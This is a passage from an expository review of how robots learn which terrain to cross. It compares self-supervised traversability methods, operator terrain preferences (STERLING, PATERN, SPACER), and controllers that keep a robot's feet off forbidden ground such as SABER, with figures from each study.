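A person also decided where the robot went while it was learning. In the woods, the operator drove it through high grass, so it learned that high grass was passable. In the Oxford park, Mattamala and Frey trained the system on a footpath for less than two minutes, then switched learning off so that its predictions would "strictly" mimic the human preference shown in the demonstration. The robot then followed footpaths for 0.5, 0.55 and 1.4 kilometres, mostly keeping to the middle and avoiding the grass. Operators corrected it at junctions. They also corrected it when it mistook patches of mud for the path, which it did after the team loosened the settings for one of the runs.

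ANYmal can walk on a lawn. The grass scored low only because the operator had stayed off it and it didn't look like gravel. A low score can therefore mean either that the robot struggled on similar ground or that the driver never took it there, and the planner can't distinguish the two from the score. This is convenient when engineers want the scores to reflect an operator's wishes. But a score from "the robot's own experience" may then reflect a human wish that nobody stated, just as the farmer's mark may reflect a belief. Similarly, a high score doesn't show that anybody allows the robot to go there.

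Humans contribute even more to *Watch Your STEPP* (Ægidius, Hadjivelichkov and colleagues, 2025), where the training data come from people walking. The team carried a camera and a laser scanner through forests and buildings, projected each walker's path onto the images and added 27,000 simulated images to about 61,000 real ones. As in Wild Visual Navigation, a network learned to reconstruct the ground along the path, and a high reconstruction error marked ground to avoid. Unlike Wild Visual Navigation, the method has no speed score, so all ground that someone walked on counts equally.

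This approach needs no robot to collect the data. In three outdoor scenes, it let the robot ANYmal walk through short and tall grass and avoid trees and a rope fence. With a planner that judged terrain by height, the robot failed in one of these scenes and walked unevenly in the other two. On 500 forest images that the team labelled by hand, accuracy was 83.5 per cent with all the training data and 43.8 per cent with indoor data alone. The team chose the cut-off that gave each version its highest accuracy, so both figures are somewhat inflated.

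But the network learns where people choose to walk. Ægidius and colleagues note that people prefer trails and short vegetation, even where they could walk through plants, because stones, water or mud may lie underneath. That preference is useful to a legged robot, but it comes from human bodies and caution, so it can't reveal ground that people avoid but ANYmal could cross. The team also left out terrain with large differences in height, where the robot's abilities probably differ most from a person's.

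### Missing failures

The people driving robots usually keep them off dangerous ground during training, so the robots collect many examples of ground they can cross and hardly any of ground they can't. This leaves the network with little data for finding the boundary between the two. *GSAT* (Cho, Park and colleagues, 2026) calls this the positive-only learning problem.

The driver's skill makes this worse. Suppose that a tenth of the grass in a meadow is boggy and that the robot would get stuck in half of the boggy places. On a random route through the grass, it would get stuck in 5 per cent of the places it stepped. But a driver who can recognize the bog steers around it, so the record contains no failures and no information about why the driver avoided those places. If the wet and dry grass look alike to the camera, the network will rate both as passable. The planner then applies to all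 grass a success rate measured only on grass that the driver considered safe.

Frey and colleagues describe an earlier wheeled robot that used a bumper to record negative examples. This is a reasonable way to learn about obstacles the robot can safely bump into, such as tree trunks, but not about cliffs. Cho and colleagues instead flipped and rotated laser scans of the ground and tilted them to imitate slopes, assuming that any slope up to the measured one is passable. This gives the network more varied examples of success but none of failure. Their system uses the same speed score as Wild Visual Navigation, but the public recordings they trained on for one set of tests didn't include the commanded speed, so they gave all visited ground a score of 1. Those scores therefore showed where someone had driven the vehicle, but not how well it had moved.

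The bias affects how much the robot's experience should count against a human warning. If the farmer marks a wet corner of the meadow and the robot's record shows only successes on grass, the warning and the record may not conflict, because the record may contain no crossings of wet ground.

### What speed doesn't measure

Speed may be the wrong thing to record, even on ground the robot has visited. A robot can keep up its commanded speed right until it falls, and harmless grass can slow it down. Frey and colleagues acknowledge that speed error doesn't capture every way a robot interacts with the ground.

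*STATE-NAV* (Yoon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in simulation on Digit, a two-legged robot. The team recorded several signals in each stride as Digit walked over random slopes and bumps, then checked how well each signal predicted a fall within the next two steps. They measured this with AUC, the probability that a stride before a fall has a higher risk score than a stride not followed by one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

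| Signal | AUC for predicting a fall |
|---|---|
| Speed error (traction) | 0.770 |
| Energy use | 0.784 |
| Body motion sensor, better of two measures | 0.837 |
| Sideways centre of pressure | 0.879 |
| Angle between body and standing foot | 0.906 |

Speed error did worst of the eight signals the team compared. The angle did best, probably because a two-legged robot losing its balance puts its foot further out to recover. Yoon and colleagues trained a network to predict this angle from the shape of the ground and the commanded speed. In ten simulated runs over a ramp course, a planner using their method reached the goal every time. A planner using a foothold score designed for four-legged robots succeeded in two or five runs out of ten, depending on its settings.

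The results show that engineers can't assume a convenient signal measures the danger they care about, but can check whether it does. They don't show that speed error is a poor signal for ANYmal, which has four feet to catch itself with. Checking was easy here because falls in a simulator do no damage. Yoon and colleagues also changed what the robot reports about the ground. Their map gives the fastest speed at which the predicted instability stays below a limit, rather than a score. The user sets the limit, so a person still decides how much risk is acceptable.

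### One robot's record on another robot

A robot can't use another robot's experience without accounting for the differences between them. If engineers pool data from a legged and a wheeled robot, stairs recorded as passable for the first should count as impassable for the second. In *Towards Capability-Aware Traversability Navigation for Unstructured Environments*, Capezzuto, Tommaselli and colleagues (2026) trained a single network on data from several robots and gave it each robot's profile, a list of scores for ten types of terrain, such as how suitable stairs are for wheels.

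When the team switched from the wheeled to the legged profile, the average score correctly rose more on paths that people had drawn for legged robots (14.2 per cent) than on paths for wheeled ones (2.8 per cent). However, the network could barely pick out ground that suits only one of the two robots. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.567 for the wheeled profile and 0.540 for the legged one. With identical profiles for all robots, it scored 0.543 and 0.517, so information about the robot's abilities helped very little.

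The profiles also didn't come from experience. A vision-language model scored the terrains for each robot, using pictures and a description of the robot. If a score was low enough, the software removed that terrain from the positive examples. In effect, the system corrects one robot's experience with a general estimate of what another robot's body can handle. In field trials, a legged robot completed a forest route in ten out of ten attempts, and a wheeled robot avoided a staircase in seven out of ten. Capezzuto and colleagues attribute the three failures to the route planner, which cut across ground that the network had correctly marked as hazardous.

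### Self-made labels against human labels

*FLINT* (Bonilla, Boisvert and colleagues, 2026) directly compares labels from driving with labels from people. The team trained four versions of a small network and ran each on a Husky, a four-wheeled robot, over the same route of about 1.1 kilometres on the same day. One version learned from about 3,000 images in which people had marked the passable ground. The other three learned from recordings of an all-terrain vehicle and differed in how far they extended the evidence from its track.

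The narrowest method counted only the strip under the wheels as passable and used the ground beyond a margin on either side as negative examples. The second grouped similar-looking parts of each image and counted any group that the track crossed as passable. The third used a segmentation model to outline whole surfaces, such as a dirt trail, and counted a surface as passable if the track covered at least 5 per cent of it. It treated only sky as definitely impassable and left other unvisited surfaces unlabelled, because not having driven on grass, for example, doesn't show that grass is impassable.

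| Training labels | Autonomous driving | Operator takeovers | Overlap with human-labelled test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track extended to whole surfaces | 99.0% | 3 | 0.749 |
| Track extended to similar-looking groups | 97.7% | 3 | 0.418 |
| Human labels | 96.3% | 7 | 0.824 |
| Track alone | 87.5% | 8 | 0.366 |

The method mattered more than whether the labels were human or self-made. Two of the self-supervised versions did better on the route than the human-labelled one, but the version that used only the track did clearly worse. Its results suggest that treating ground as bad because the driver didn't use it noticeably hurts performance.

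The lead over human labels is less certain. Each version made only one run, and two equally good versions would produce a split at least as uneven as three takeovers to seven about a third of the time. The count also includes small corrections at sharp turns, where the terrain estimate was right and the planner caused the problem. On another measure from the same runs, which compared the cost of the driven path with that of random alternatives, the human-labelled version came second of the four.

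Bonilla and colleagues conclude that labels a robot collects itself can match or exceed human ones. But the labels used to train the Husky's system came from the larger all-terrain vehicle. The researchers warn that a vehicle able to crush a bush will label it passable, and that the label stays the same when a smaller robot uses it. The trial therefore compares human judgement with another machine's experience, and labels from the Husky's own experience might have worked better.

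They also rebuilt Wild Visual Navigation and ran it on 24 recordings of the Husky's drives. On average, it rated the path the robot had taken as no better than a random one, while their own three versions rated it as better than at least roughly three-quarters of the alternatives. This gives some reason to doubt that a method tuned on one robot will work on another, though running a rebuilt program on recordings isn't a fair test of the original on ANYmal.

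The human-labelled version ranked first of the four on the test images but third on the route. People had also labelled the test images, so that test measured agreement with human judgement rather than the ability to get through the route. An engineer who looked only at the image results would have picked the human-labelled version and had no reason to try the others outside.

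## Operators' terrain preferences and how the ground feels

Everyone in the Husky trial wanted a vehicle that finished the route without help. Operators often want more, such as a smooth ride or an undamaged flower bed, so a robot may be wrong to cross ground that it could cross easily. Three systems turn how the ground feels to the robot into costs for a planner, but they differ greatly in how much say the operator has. RCA (2022) assumes that people want a smooth ride. STERLING (2023) asks the operator to rank the terrains. PATERN (2023) takes a ranking the operator has already given and extends it to new ground that feels familiar.

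The planner in STERLING and PATERN picks the path Γ with the lowest total of

J(Γ, G) = J_goal(Γ, G) + J_pref(Γ).

The first term grows with the distance between the end of the path and the goal G. The second grows as the path covers more terrain that the operator dislikes. RCA's cost map serves the same purpose as the second term, but it measures discomfort instead of the operator's dislikes.

### Comfort measured from shaking

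*RCA* (Yao, Zhang and Oh, 2022) describes a cost map for a robotic wheelchair. The researchers first drove a tracked vehicle around a city for two hours. They recorded how fast it rolled from side to side, how fast it pitched forwards and backwards, and how hard it accelerated up and down, 200 times a second. Software split these recordings into windows of just over a second, calculated how strong the shaking was at each frequency, and then sorted the windows into three groups with the help of images of the ground.

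The cost of sample i in group k is

T_i = ω_k Σ_d M_{d,k} · A_{d,i}.

A_{d,i} lists the strength of the shaking at each frequency for signal d, and M_{d,k} is the average of these lists for group k. Their product is large if the vehicle shook hard at the frequencies where shaking is usually strong in that group. The engineers set the weight ω_k, which spaces the groups apart. Finally, as in Wild Visual Navigation, a network learned to predict the cost from a picture.

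The amount of shaking comes from experience, but the engineers supplied the rule that more shaking is worse. Their reason was that sudden movements can injure or frighten wheelchair users.

The team tested the wheelchair in five urban scenes that included kerbs, grass, gravel and tactile paving (the raised paving that guides blind pedestrians). They compared RCA with a planner that judged the shape of the ground and another that sorted the ground into classes. RCA took a detour to a ramp to avoid a kerb, and it kept off vegetation even when the shortest path led through it. Fifty-five people recruited online then ranked videos of the three systems. RCA was the most likely to be ranked first on each of the five criteria, which included safety and overall preference, though it didn't do consistently well in every scene.

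The raters' rankings for stability agreed fairly well with the measured intensity of motion. The correlation was between 0.61 and 0.70 for pitching, rolling and vertical motion, and 0.80 for turning, which RCA's cost formula leaves out. The raters watched the rides on video, which shows turning clearly but not vibration, so a passenger might have ranked the rides differently. Passengers also differ. Someone late for a train may prefer a bumpy shortcut, but RCA gives them no way to ask for it.

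### Asking the operator to rank terrains

In *STERLING*, Karnan, Yang and colleagues (2023) used a robot's experience to tell terrains apart and had a person rank them. They steered Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, over eight kinds of ground on a university campus in Texas, including cement, grass, mulch and marble rocks. The training doesn't require terrain names or an expert driver.

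The software cuts out pictures of each half-metre square the robot stepped on, taken from up to 20 earlier viewpoints. It pairs them with two seconds of readings from the motion sensor, the joints and the feet. One network turns each picture into a short list of numbers, and another does the same for the readings. Training minimizes

L(v₁, v₂) + ½ [L(v₁, f) + L(v₂, f)],

where v₁ and v₂ describe two pictures of the same square and f describes how it felt. L is small when two descriptions match, and it includes terms that stop the networks from describing all ground identically. As a result, a sunlit pavement and a shaded one should get similar descriptions because they feel the same underfoot.

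The software then groups similar descriptions and shows the operator sample pictures from each group. The operator ranks the groups, and another small network learns a utility u that is higher for preferred terrain. The planner minimizes

J(Γ, G) = w J_geom(Γ, G) + (1 − w) J_terrain(Γ),

J_terrain(Γ) = (1 / (N + 1)) Σ_n γⁿ e^{−u(v_n)}.

J_geom covers progress towards the goal and avoidance of solid obstacles. The sum runs over the N + 1 squares along the path, and γ is 0.8, so nearer squares count more. Engineers choose w, which determines how far the robot will detour to satisfy the operator's preferences.

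Karnan and colleagues acknowledge that a ranking doesn't determine the costs. "Sidewalk over grass" fits utilities of 2 and 1.9, which make the cost of grass about 10 per cent higher than that of sidewalk. It fits utilities of 2 and 0.1 equally well, and then the cost of grass is almost seven times as high. The robot would take different routes in the two cases, even though the operator's stated preference is the same.

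The team compared six methods in five places, running each method five times in each place. A trial failed if the robot missed the goal or crossed terrain that the operator ranked below the terrain on their demonstrated route. STERLING and a network trained with human terrain labels each succeeded in all 25 trials, while RCA succeeded in nine. The comparison has weaknesses. The operator was the paper's first author, and the team had to rebuild RCA because its code wasn't public. RCA's failures could therefore come from poor terrain recognition as much as from ignoring the operator.

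### Sidewalk, grass and bush

A test in a sixth location, with sidewalk, grass and bushes, separates the two explanations. The operator ranked the same terrain in two ways. In the first ranking, sidewalk was best, then grass, then bushes. In the second, sidewalk and grass tied, and bushes were still worst. The team kept STERLING's terrain descriptions the same for both rankings.

| Method | Sidewalk best, then grass, then bush | Sidewalk and grass equal, bush worst |
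|---|---|---|
| Ground shape only | 0/5 | 5/5 |
| RCA | 5/5 | 0/5 |
| SE-R (groups terrain by sound) | 5/5 | 4/5 |
| GANav (terrain classes with hand-set costs) | 4/5 | 5/5 |
| Human terrain labels | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| STERLING | 5/5 | 5/5 |

RCA followed the operator's first ranking in all five trials, so it could evidently recognize the terrain well enough, but it never followed the second ranking in the same place. It scores terrain by feel alone, so its scores didn't change when the operator's ranking did. The planner that used only the ground's shape had the opposite results for the same reason. Each method succeeded only when the operator's ranking happened to match what the method would have done anyway.

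It's less clear how RCA broke the rule in the second case. Staying on the sidewalk when grass is equally acceptable may waste time, but the stated rule doesn't count it as a failure if the robot reaches the goal. RCA must have missed the goal, entered the bushes or been held to a stricter standard. Karnan and colleagues attribute the result only to RCA's use of motion readings to set costs.

The operator's preference doesn't contradict the robot's experience of the ground. Grass may well shake the robot more than a sidewalk does, and an operator can know this and not mind.

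Leaving the ranking to a person also makes it easier to share experience between robots. The team put the image network trained on Spot's data into Jackal, a small wheeled robot. Jackal reached its goal in the same place while following the first ranking. The network only had to tell sidewalk from grass and bush, so it didn't need to predict whether wheels could cross them. This was a demonstration, and the team gave no success rate.

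In a longer test, Spot followed a three-mile trail beside a river with two manual interventions. The operator had ranked cement and dirt equally, then grass, then marble rocks.

### Extending a preference to new ground

STERLING needs a ranking for every terrain the robot meets. *Wait, That Feels Familiar* (Karnan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced PATERN for new terrain that nobody is available to rank. If the operator prefers concrete to marble rocks, and a pebble pavement feels like concrete to the robot, PATERN assumes the operator would also prefer the pebble pavement to the rocks.

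The robot starts with known terrains that the operator has ranked. One network describes the terrain's appearance with eight numbers and another describes its feel with eight more. Two further networks estimate the operator's utility, one from each description, and training makes them agree on known ground. PATERN then handles new ground as follows:

1. The robot walks over it and records pictures and readings. If the two utility estimates differ widely, the software treats the ground as new.
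2. The software groups the new readings and looks for the known terrain with the most similar feel. It accepts a match only within a set distance, which the team fixed at 1.0.
3. The new ground inherits the rank of the matching terrain.
4. The software retrains the picture networks with this rank, so that the robot can recognize the ground from a distance.

The planner again adds a goal cost to a preference cost, which here is the sum of e^{−u} along the path. It uses only the utility estimated from pictures.

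The team trained Spot in sunshine on concrete, grass and marble rocks, which the operator preferred in that order. The first test site had no new terrain, and the robot followed the preferences without adapting. The other two had new terrain or shadows, and the team ran tests there by day and by night. They measured how much of each path lay on ground that suited the operator, and how far it strayed from a path steered by a person. The second measure was the Hausdorff distance, the largest gap between any point on one path and the nearest point on the other.

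| Test | Distance on preferred ground, before and after adapting | Gap from the person's path, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Pebble pavement, day | 94.1% → 100% | 2.3 → 0.6 |
| Pebble pavement, night | 71.6% → 98.2% | 2.3 → 1.1 |
| Bush and tree shadows, day | 81.3% → 100% | 2.3 → 0.9 |
| Bush and tree shadows, night | 100% → 100% | 5.8 → 0.8 |

Both measures are necessary because a robot can spend all its time on preferred ground without reaching the goal, as the unadapted version did in the last row. After adapting, the robot reached the goal in all four tests.

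A network trained with human labels strayed slightly less than PATERN by day but much more by night, with gaps of 2.7 and 6.7. It was trained only on daytime data, whereas PATERN had adapted to night recordings from the same place, so this doesn't show that inherited ranks are better than human ones. A robot using PATERN also walked the three-mile trail, with about five minutes of extra training data and one terrain-related intervention.

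Researchers now commonly test a robot's path by comparing it with a person's, because they have no other standard for checking preferences. *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (2026) notes that traversability depends on the robot's body, the terrain and the operator's preference, and that none of these has a standard label. It therefore scores cost maps by how closely the resulting paths match 356 routes driven by people. But a matching path doesn't show why the person avoided something, and PATERN's guess depends on the reason.

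### A lawn and a newly seeded bed

Suppose a gardener lets the robot cross the lawn but wants it to stay off a newly seeded bed. Both are soft, level and slightly damp. The robot has never seen bare soil, so the picture network gives the bed a low utility of 0.3, and so a cost of 0.74. The robot then happens to walk across a corner of the bed. The readings are at a distance of 0.4 from those for the lawn, well within the limit of 1.0, so the robot gives the bed the same rank as the lawn. If the lawn's utility is 1.5, the bed's cost falls to about 0.22 after retraining, and the robot becomes more likely to cross any bed that looks like it.

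The readings were correct, because the bed did feel like the lawn. The mistake was assuming that the gardener's reason for allowing the lawn also covered the bed. As with the farmer's hay, more crossings wouldn't correct that assumption.

A robot using STERLING could ask the gardener about the bed only if STERLING put the bed and the lawn in separate groups. STERLING's training makes its descriptions of ground that feels the same more alike. This helps it match pavements seen in different light, but it could also blur the one visual difference the gardener cares about.

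The introduction to *Wait, That Feels Familiar* gives protecting flower beds and reducing wear on the robot as reasons for terrain preferences. PATERN is much better suited to reducing wear than to protecting flower beds. Karnan and colleagues accept that nobody can know an operator's true preference without asking, and present the method as a plausible guess for when the operator is away. Karnan's doctoral dissertation, *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024), similarly limits the claim to specific conditions.

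Similarity of feel is good evidence that an operator's preference extends to other ground when the reason for it is something the robot's sensors register, such as grip, bumps or sinking. An operator who avoids marble rocks because the robot stumbles on them will probably avoid other ground that makes it stumble. The evidence is even stronger when only the ground's appearance has changed, as with concrete at night.

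How the ground feels is poor evidence when the operator's reason for a preference concerns damage to the ground, who owns it or what the robot will carry indoors on its feet. A neighbour's lawn, for example, feels the same to the robot as the operator's. Feel can also mislead the robot about rare dangers, since thin ice may feel like thick ice until it breaks.

PATERN's experiments mostly cover places where the operator's preferences and a smooth ride evidently favour much the same ground. RCA, which uses no input from the operator, still kept 97 to 100 per cent of its path on preferred ground in the daytime tests. The tests therefore provide little evidence about what happens when preference and smoothness conflict.

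Designers could check the utility estimated from feel against the operator's existing rankings before trusting it. If the operator has ranked two terrains differently although they feel the same, the estimate can't match both ranks. A large error on known terrain would therefore be a sign that the operator cares about something the sensors miss. A small error doesn't rule this out, because the operator may never have had to rank a seeded bed.

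The consequences of a wrong guess matter too, as they did for the robot carrying medicine. If going round the bed takes an extra minute and reseeding it takes two hours, the robot should go round until somebody answers, unless a wrong guess is very unlikely. If the bed wrongly inherits a bad rank, the robot usually loses only the minute. It would make sense for the robot to worsen a terrain's rank automatically when the ground feels bad, but to ask the operator before improving a rank because the ground feels good.

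### Preferences with adjustable strength

A ranking of terrains can't express how much an operator prefers one to another. For example, a gardener might dislike tracks on the lawn but be furious about tracks on the seeded bed. *PACER* (Mao, Warnell and colleagues, 2024) made rankings easier to change. An operator shows the system pairs of terrain pictures, with the preferred one first, and a network produces a new cost map without retraining. But PACER assumes evenly spaced costs, so the middle one of three terrains always gets a cost of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

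Mao, Warnell and colleagues (2025), in *Terrain Costmap Generation via Scaled Preference Conditioning*, added a strength to each pair in a system called SPACER. The operator clicks on two patches of ground and gives a number s from 0 (no preference) to 1 (the strongest). The system relates s to the costs H₁ and H₂ of the preferred and less preferred terrain by

(s + 1) / 2 = 1 / (1 + e^{−(H₂ − H₁)}).

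This is the same curve that reward models use for human comparisons, applied in reverse. Solving for the gap gives H₂ − H₁ = ln((1 + s) / (1 − s)), so a strength of 0.5 means a gap of 1.1 and a strength of 0.9 means a gap of 2.9. Training then keeps the map's costs between 0 and 1, so only the relative sizes of the gaps matter.

How strongly an operator prefers sidewalk to lawn can change a robot's route, even when the ranking of the two stays the same. Suppose the robot can take 25 metres of sidewalk, at a penalty of 0.2 per metre, or cut across 10 metres of lawn. The sidewalk's total penalty is 5. If the preference is weak, the lawn's penalty might be 0.3 per metre, or 3 in total, and the robot cuts across. If the preference is strong, the lawn's penalty might be 0.6 per metre, or 6 in total, and the robot stays on the sidewalk.

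Mao and colleagues tested this in simulation by planning routes on aerial maps of seven areas. They defined the true costs and measured regret, the extra cost of the planned route over the best one. SPACER had the lowest regret in five areas, including one where its regret was 7.5 and PACER's was 71.7. PACER did better than SPACER in the other two, with 6.8 against 25.5 and 7.7 against 16.2. Because the experimenters set the true costs, the test shows that SPACER can follow stated preference strengths but doesn't show whether people can state them accurately.

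Mao and colleagues also describe the strength as a measure of certainty, which is different from importance. A gardener may be unsure whether a patch has been seeded but care a great deal if it has, while another may be certain that they slightly prefer the path to the lawn. A single number can't show whether someone is unsure or has only a mild preference.

SPACER judges terrain from images alone, with no input for how the ground feels. If a delivery robot struggles in tall grass, the operator has to notice and strengthen the preference for pavement. This gives the operator full control over the terrain weights, but the robot can't use its experience to correct a mistaken belief behind them. Even the strongest preference adds only a finite penalty, so the robot will cross a seeded bed the operator wants it to avoid if the way round is long enough. Prohibiting terrain outright needs a different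 kind of rule, which some walking robots apply to single footsteps.

A more recent system, *PATH* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), does combine the vehicle's motion with the operator's preferences. It advises people who steer off-road vehicles remotely. Its network uses camera and laser data and three seconds of the vehicle's speed, turning and tilt to propose several cost maps and speed maps learned from human driving. A questionnaire gives each operator a score from −1 for bold to 1 for cautious. For cautious operators, the software gives more weight to the highest proposed costs and recommends lower speeds.

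In a study with 15 operators and 225 drives, scores on a standard workload questionnaire averaged 22.2 with the recommendations and 34.7 without them. But the risk score describes how much risk a person accepts in general. A bold driver and a cautious one may both want to keep off the seeded bed, and neither can express that by changing their risk score.

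## Ground a robot can step on but should not

A planner can keep the robot's route beside the gardener's seeded bed, but it doesn't control where each foot lands, so a hind foot can still end up in the soil. To prevent this, the walking controller itself needs information about which ground is forbidden.

Most controllers don't get this information. Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2026) explain in *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* that engineers train controllers in simulation and often give them the shape of the ground rather than colour images, which are hard to simulate realistically. The review describes combining scene understanding with careful foot placement as a gap in current robots' abilities. Two systems from late 2026 were built to fill this gap. In SABER, people decide which kinds of ground are forbidden, and the controller learns to keep the robot's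 feet off them. In ROAM, a vision-language model makes these judgements from camera images while the robot walks.

### Two identical stones

Suppose a robot has to cross a row of stepping stones that all have the same shape, and the owner has forbidden it to touch some of them. If the robot senses only shape, a forbidden stone and a permitted one give the same observation o. The policy chooses its action from the observation, so

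if o₁ = o₂, then π(a | o₁) = π(a | o₂)

for every action a, where π(a | o) is the probability of taking action a. Palanivelu, Sze and colleagues (2026), who make this argument in *SABER*, conclude that no change to the reward and no amount of extra training can solve the problem.

Training can't teach the robot to tell forbidden stones from permitted ones, but it can find whether stepping on every stone or avoiding every stone loses less reward. In an invented example, the robot loses 1 point for avoiding a stone and 2.5 points for stepping on a forbidden one. If 30 per cent of the stones are forbidden, stepping on every stone loses an average of 0.75 points per stone, so a well-trained policy steps on them all. If half are forbidden, the average loss rises to 1.25 points, so the policy avoids them all, including the permitted ones.

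Touch doesn't help either, because both stones push back on the foot in the same way. The penalty for touching the wrong one exists only in the simulator, where engineers programmed it. Breaking some prohibitions does have a physical effect the robot can feel. If it steps on a fragile box, for example, it feels the box give way, but by then the box is broken. Even then, its sensors don't register whether anybody wanted the box. More walking therefore improves a robot's estimate of what it can cross, but not its estimate of what people allow.

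### When shape gives a clue

Shape can still be useful evidence if the forbidden things usually stick up from the floor. SemLoco, which Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present in *Watch Your Step*, is meant to keep a four-legged robot from treading on cables and small devices indoors. Engineers give each class of object a fragility φ between 0 and 1. A vision network estimates which class each map cell g belongs to, and the software calculates the cell's expected fragility:

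M(g) = Σ_c P(c | g) φ(c).

For example, a cell with a 70 per cent chance of containing a cable (fragility 0.9) and a 30 per cent chance of being bare floor (fragility 0) scores 0.63.

A separate search then chooses each foothold. It starts from the place where the foot would normally land at the commanded speed and compares the points around it. The search penalizes moving the foot sideways the most, because that threatens the robot's balance, and shortening the step the least. Touching an object adds a much larger penalty. During training, the policy earns a reward for putting its foot on the point with the lowest total penalty.

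Palanivelu and colleagues note that all of SemLoco's obstacles protrude from a flat floor, and that a version using only heights succeeded just as often when there was little clutter. In those conditions, the robot could protect fragile objects by avoiding bumps. They make a similar point about the footstep planner in *QuadPiPS* (Asselmeier, Zhao and Vela, 2025), which labels ground as "steppable" or not. The labels depend on shape, so they indicate whether the robot can step somewhere, not whether it is allowed to.

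A robot can't easily detect flat objects by their height. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What the Elevation Map Cannot See*, tested a humanoid robot on floors with boxes, fallen bottles, phones and water spills. The phones were 1.4 centimetres high and the spills had no height. In five trials on each of three floors, a controller using only depth images touched a phone or a spill in all 15 trials. One that also used colour images did so in 2, although it completed only 8 without any error. The simulator used for training didn't make the spills slippery. The robot learned to avoid them because engineers ended the run when a foot touched one, so it learned about this apparently physical danger from a human rule.

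### A contact cost in every map cell

SABER's map covers an area 2 metres long and 1 metre wide, divided into 5-centimetre cells. Each cell contains four numbers, [x, y, z, r]. The first three give its position and height, and r is the contact cost, which is 0 if the robot may touch the ground there and 1 if it must not.

The controller processes the map with attention, a method that lets a neural network weight some parts of its input more heavily than others. A small network first condenses the map into 231 overlapping patches. Eight attention heads, which work in parallel, then score each patch for its relevance to the robot's current movement and the position of its feet. The contact cost already goes into the patches, but it can get lost among the information about shape. Palanivelu and colleagues therefore let it change the scores directly as well. In each head, the weights are

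softmax(q · k / √8 + B), with B = β ρ(d) r̄.

In this formula, q describes the robot's state, k describes the patch, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The added term B is the attention bias. Its last factor, r̄, is 1 if that point in the map contains any forbidden ground and 0 otherwise, so the software doesn't average away a thin pipe. The curve ρ sets how the effect changes with d, the distance from the nearest foot, and the gain β sets the effect's strength and direction.

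Each head learns its own β and ρ. The gain starts at zero and can become positive or negative, so training determines whether a head gives forbidden ground more weight or less. Six of the eight heads learned only a small gain. The head with the strongest response lowered the scores of forbidden patches 45 centimetres from the nearest foot by about 9, and hardly changed the scores of those more than a metre away. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so lowering one by 9 divides that patch's weight by about 8,000 relative to the others. The controller seems to have learned to discount forbidden ground mainly where the next step might land.

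### Separating shape from permission

The extra number, r, is useful only if the policy has to rely on it. If every pipe in training were forbidden, the policy could learn to avoid pipes by their shape and ignore r. The team therefore included permitted pipes and rails identical to the forbidden ones. Permitted and forbidden stepping stones also had the same shape. Other terrains had forbidden rings of grass level with the ground around them, or forbidden "lava" only 5 centimetres below the permitted tiles.

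Palanivelu and colleagues then tested several versions of the controller in simulation, on five kinds of terrain at the highest training difficulty. Each episode lasted ten seconds.

| Version | Forbidden contacts per episode | Success rate | Speed error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1.04 | 0.908 | 0.185 |
| Without the attention bias | 1.61 | 0.905 | 0.185 |
| Without the contact cost | 13.51 | 0.905 | 0.178 |

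An episode counted as a success if the robot reached the end without falling or hitting the ground with its body. All three versions did equally well by that standard, and the one that stepped on forbidden ground followed the speed command slightly better than the others. An engineer who measured only walking performance would have no reason to prefer the full model.

The last row overstates the effect of the contact cost alone, because that version also lacked the bias, the information about foot positions and the training penalties for forbidden contact. A version that kept the contact cost and penalties but lacked the bias and foot positions made 1.70 contacts, so the contact cost and penalties together account for almost all of the difference. But the team removed both at once, which left the policy with no incentive to avoid anything. With the penalties still in place, a policy that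 sensed only shape might have learned to avoid pipes in general, though not to distinguish the stones.

The evidence for the bias is weaker. The team trained each version only once, then repeated the tests with different terrain and commands. A version with the bias and 32 smaller heads made 1.92 contacts, more than the eight-head version without the bias. The 55 per cent rise in contacts after the team removed the bias may therefore depend on the rest of the design.

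### Boxes and rails

The team also ran the controller on a Unitree B2, a four-legged robot. A vision network, trained on more than 6,000 labelled images, recognized four things the engineers had forbidden: grass, other vegetation, pipes and cardboard boxes. In one indoor test, the robot had to cross a row of boxes and concrete rails of similar height and size. It stepped on the rails and kept its feet off the boxes, so it wasn't avoiding all raised objects.

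An outdoor test on paving tiles separated by strips of grass isolated the effect of the contact cost. The robot placed its feet on the tiles when the vision network was on, but the same controller also stepped on the grass when the network was off. The team gave no success rates for the robot trials, so the trials show that the method can work but not how often it does.

The robot's experience played no part in deciding what was forbidden. That makes sense when the question is what the robot is permitted to do, but the engineers' categories were coarse. The vision network flags all grass, so it can't keep the robot off a neighbour's lawn without also keeping it off its owner's. But the controller needs only the value of r, so a gardener could in principle mark a single bed as forbidden by hand.

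Recognition errors can also lead the robot onto forbidden ground, because the software treats ground as forbidden only if its recognition score reaches 0.5. A box that scores 0.4 counts as permitted, whether it is empty or full of glassware. A lower threshold would make sense for valuable objects, because an unnecessary detour does much less harm than a breakage.

### A command against a prohibition

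Palanivelu and colleagues acknowledge that a strong enough speed command can push the robot across forbidden ground when there is no permitted path. The reward suggests why. At each time step, the policy earns

3.5 × e^(−4‖v_cmd − v‖²)

for matching the commanded velocity v_cmd with its actual velocity v, and it loses 2.5 for a foot on forbidden ground. If the command is 1 metre per second and the robot stops at the edge, it gives up about 3.4 points at every time step for as long as it waits. At 0.3 metres per second, it gives up only about 1.1. Crossing costs points only until the robot reaches the other side. Although r = 1 is supposed to mean "must not touch", training turned the prohibition into another finite cost.

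By contrast, the 2022 walking controller hesitated at a step that was too high, despite the command to go on, because of what it had learned about the robot's body. SABER, however, has to balance two human inputs. The person with the joystick may know that the box ahead is empty, or may not have noticed the cable behind it. SABER can't tell these cases apart, and nobody explicitly decided which input should take priority.

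Avoiding forbidden ground can make a robot deviate from its commands even when a permitted path exists. In simulated navigation tests, Yao and colleagues found that a humanoid's sidesteps around hazards added up until it lost its way. When software steered it back towards each planned position, the share of runs that reached the goal without a fall or collision rose from 19.5 to 29.8 per cent. Steering it back is a good solution when the robot can obey both the command and the prohibition, but not when the only way forward is forbidden.

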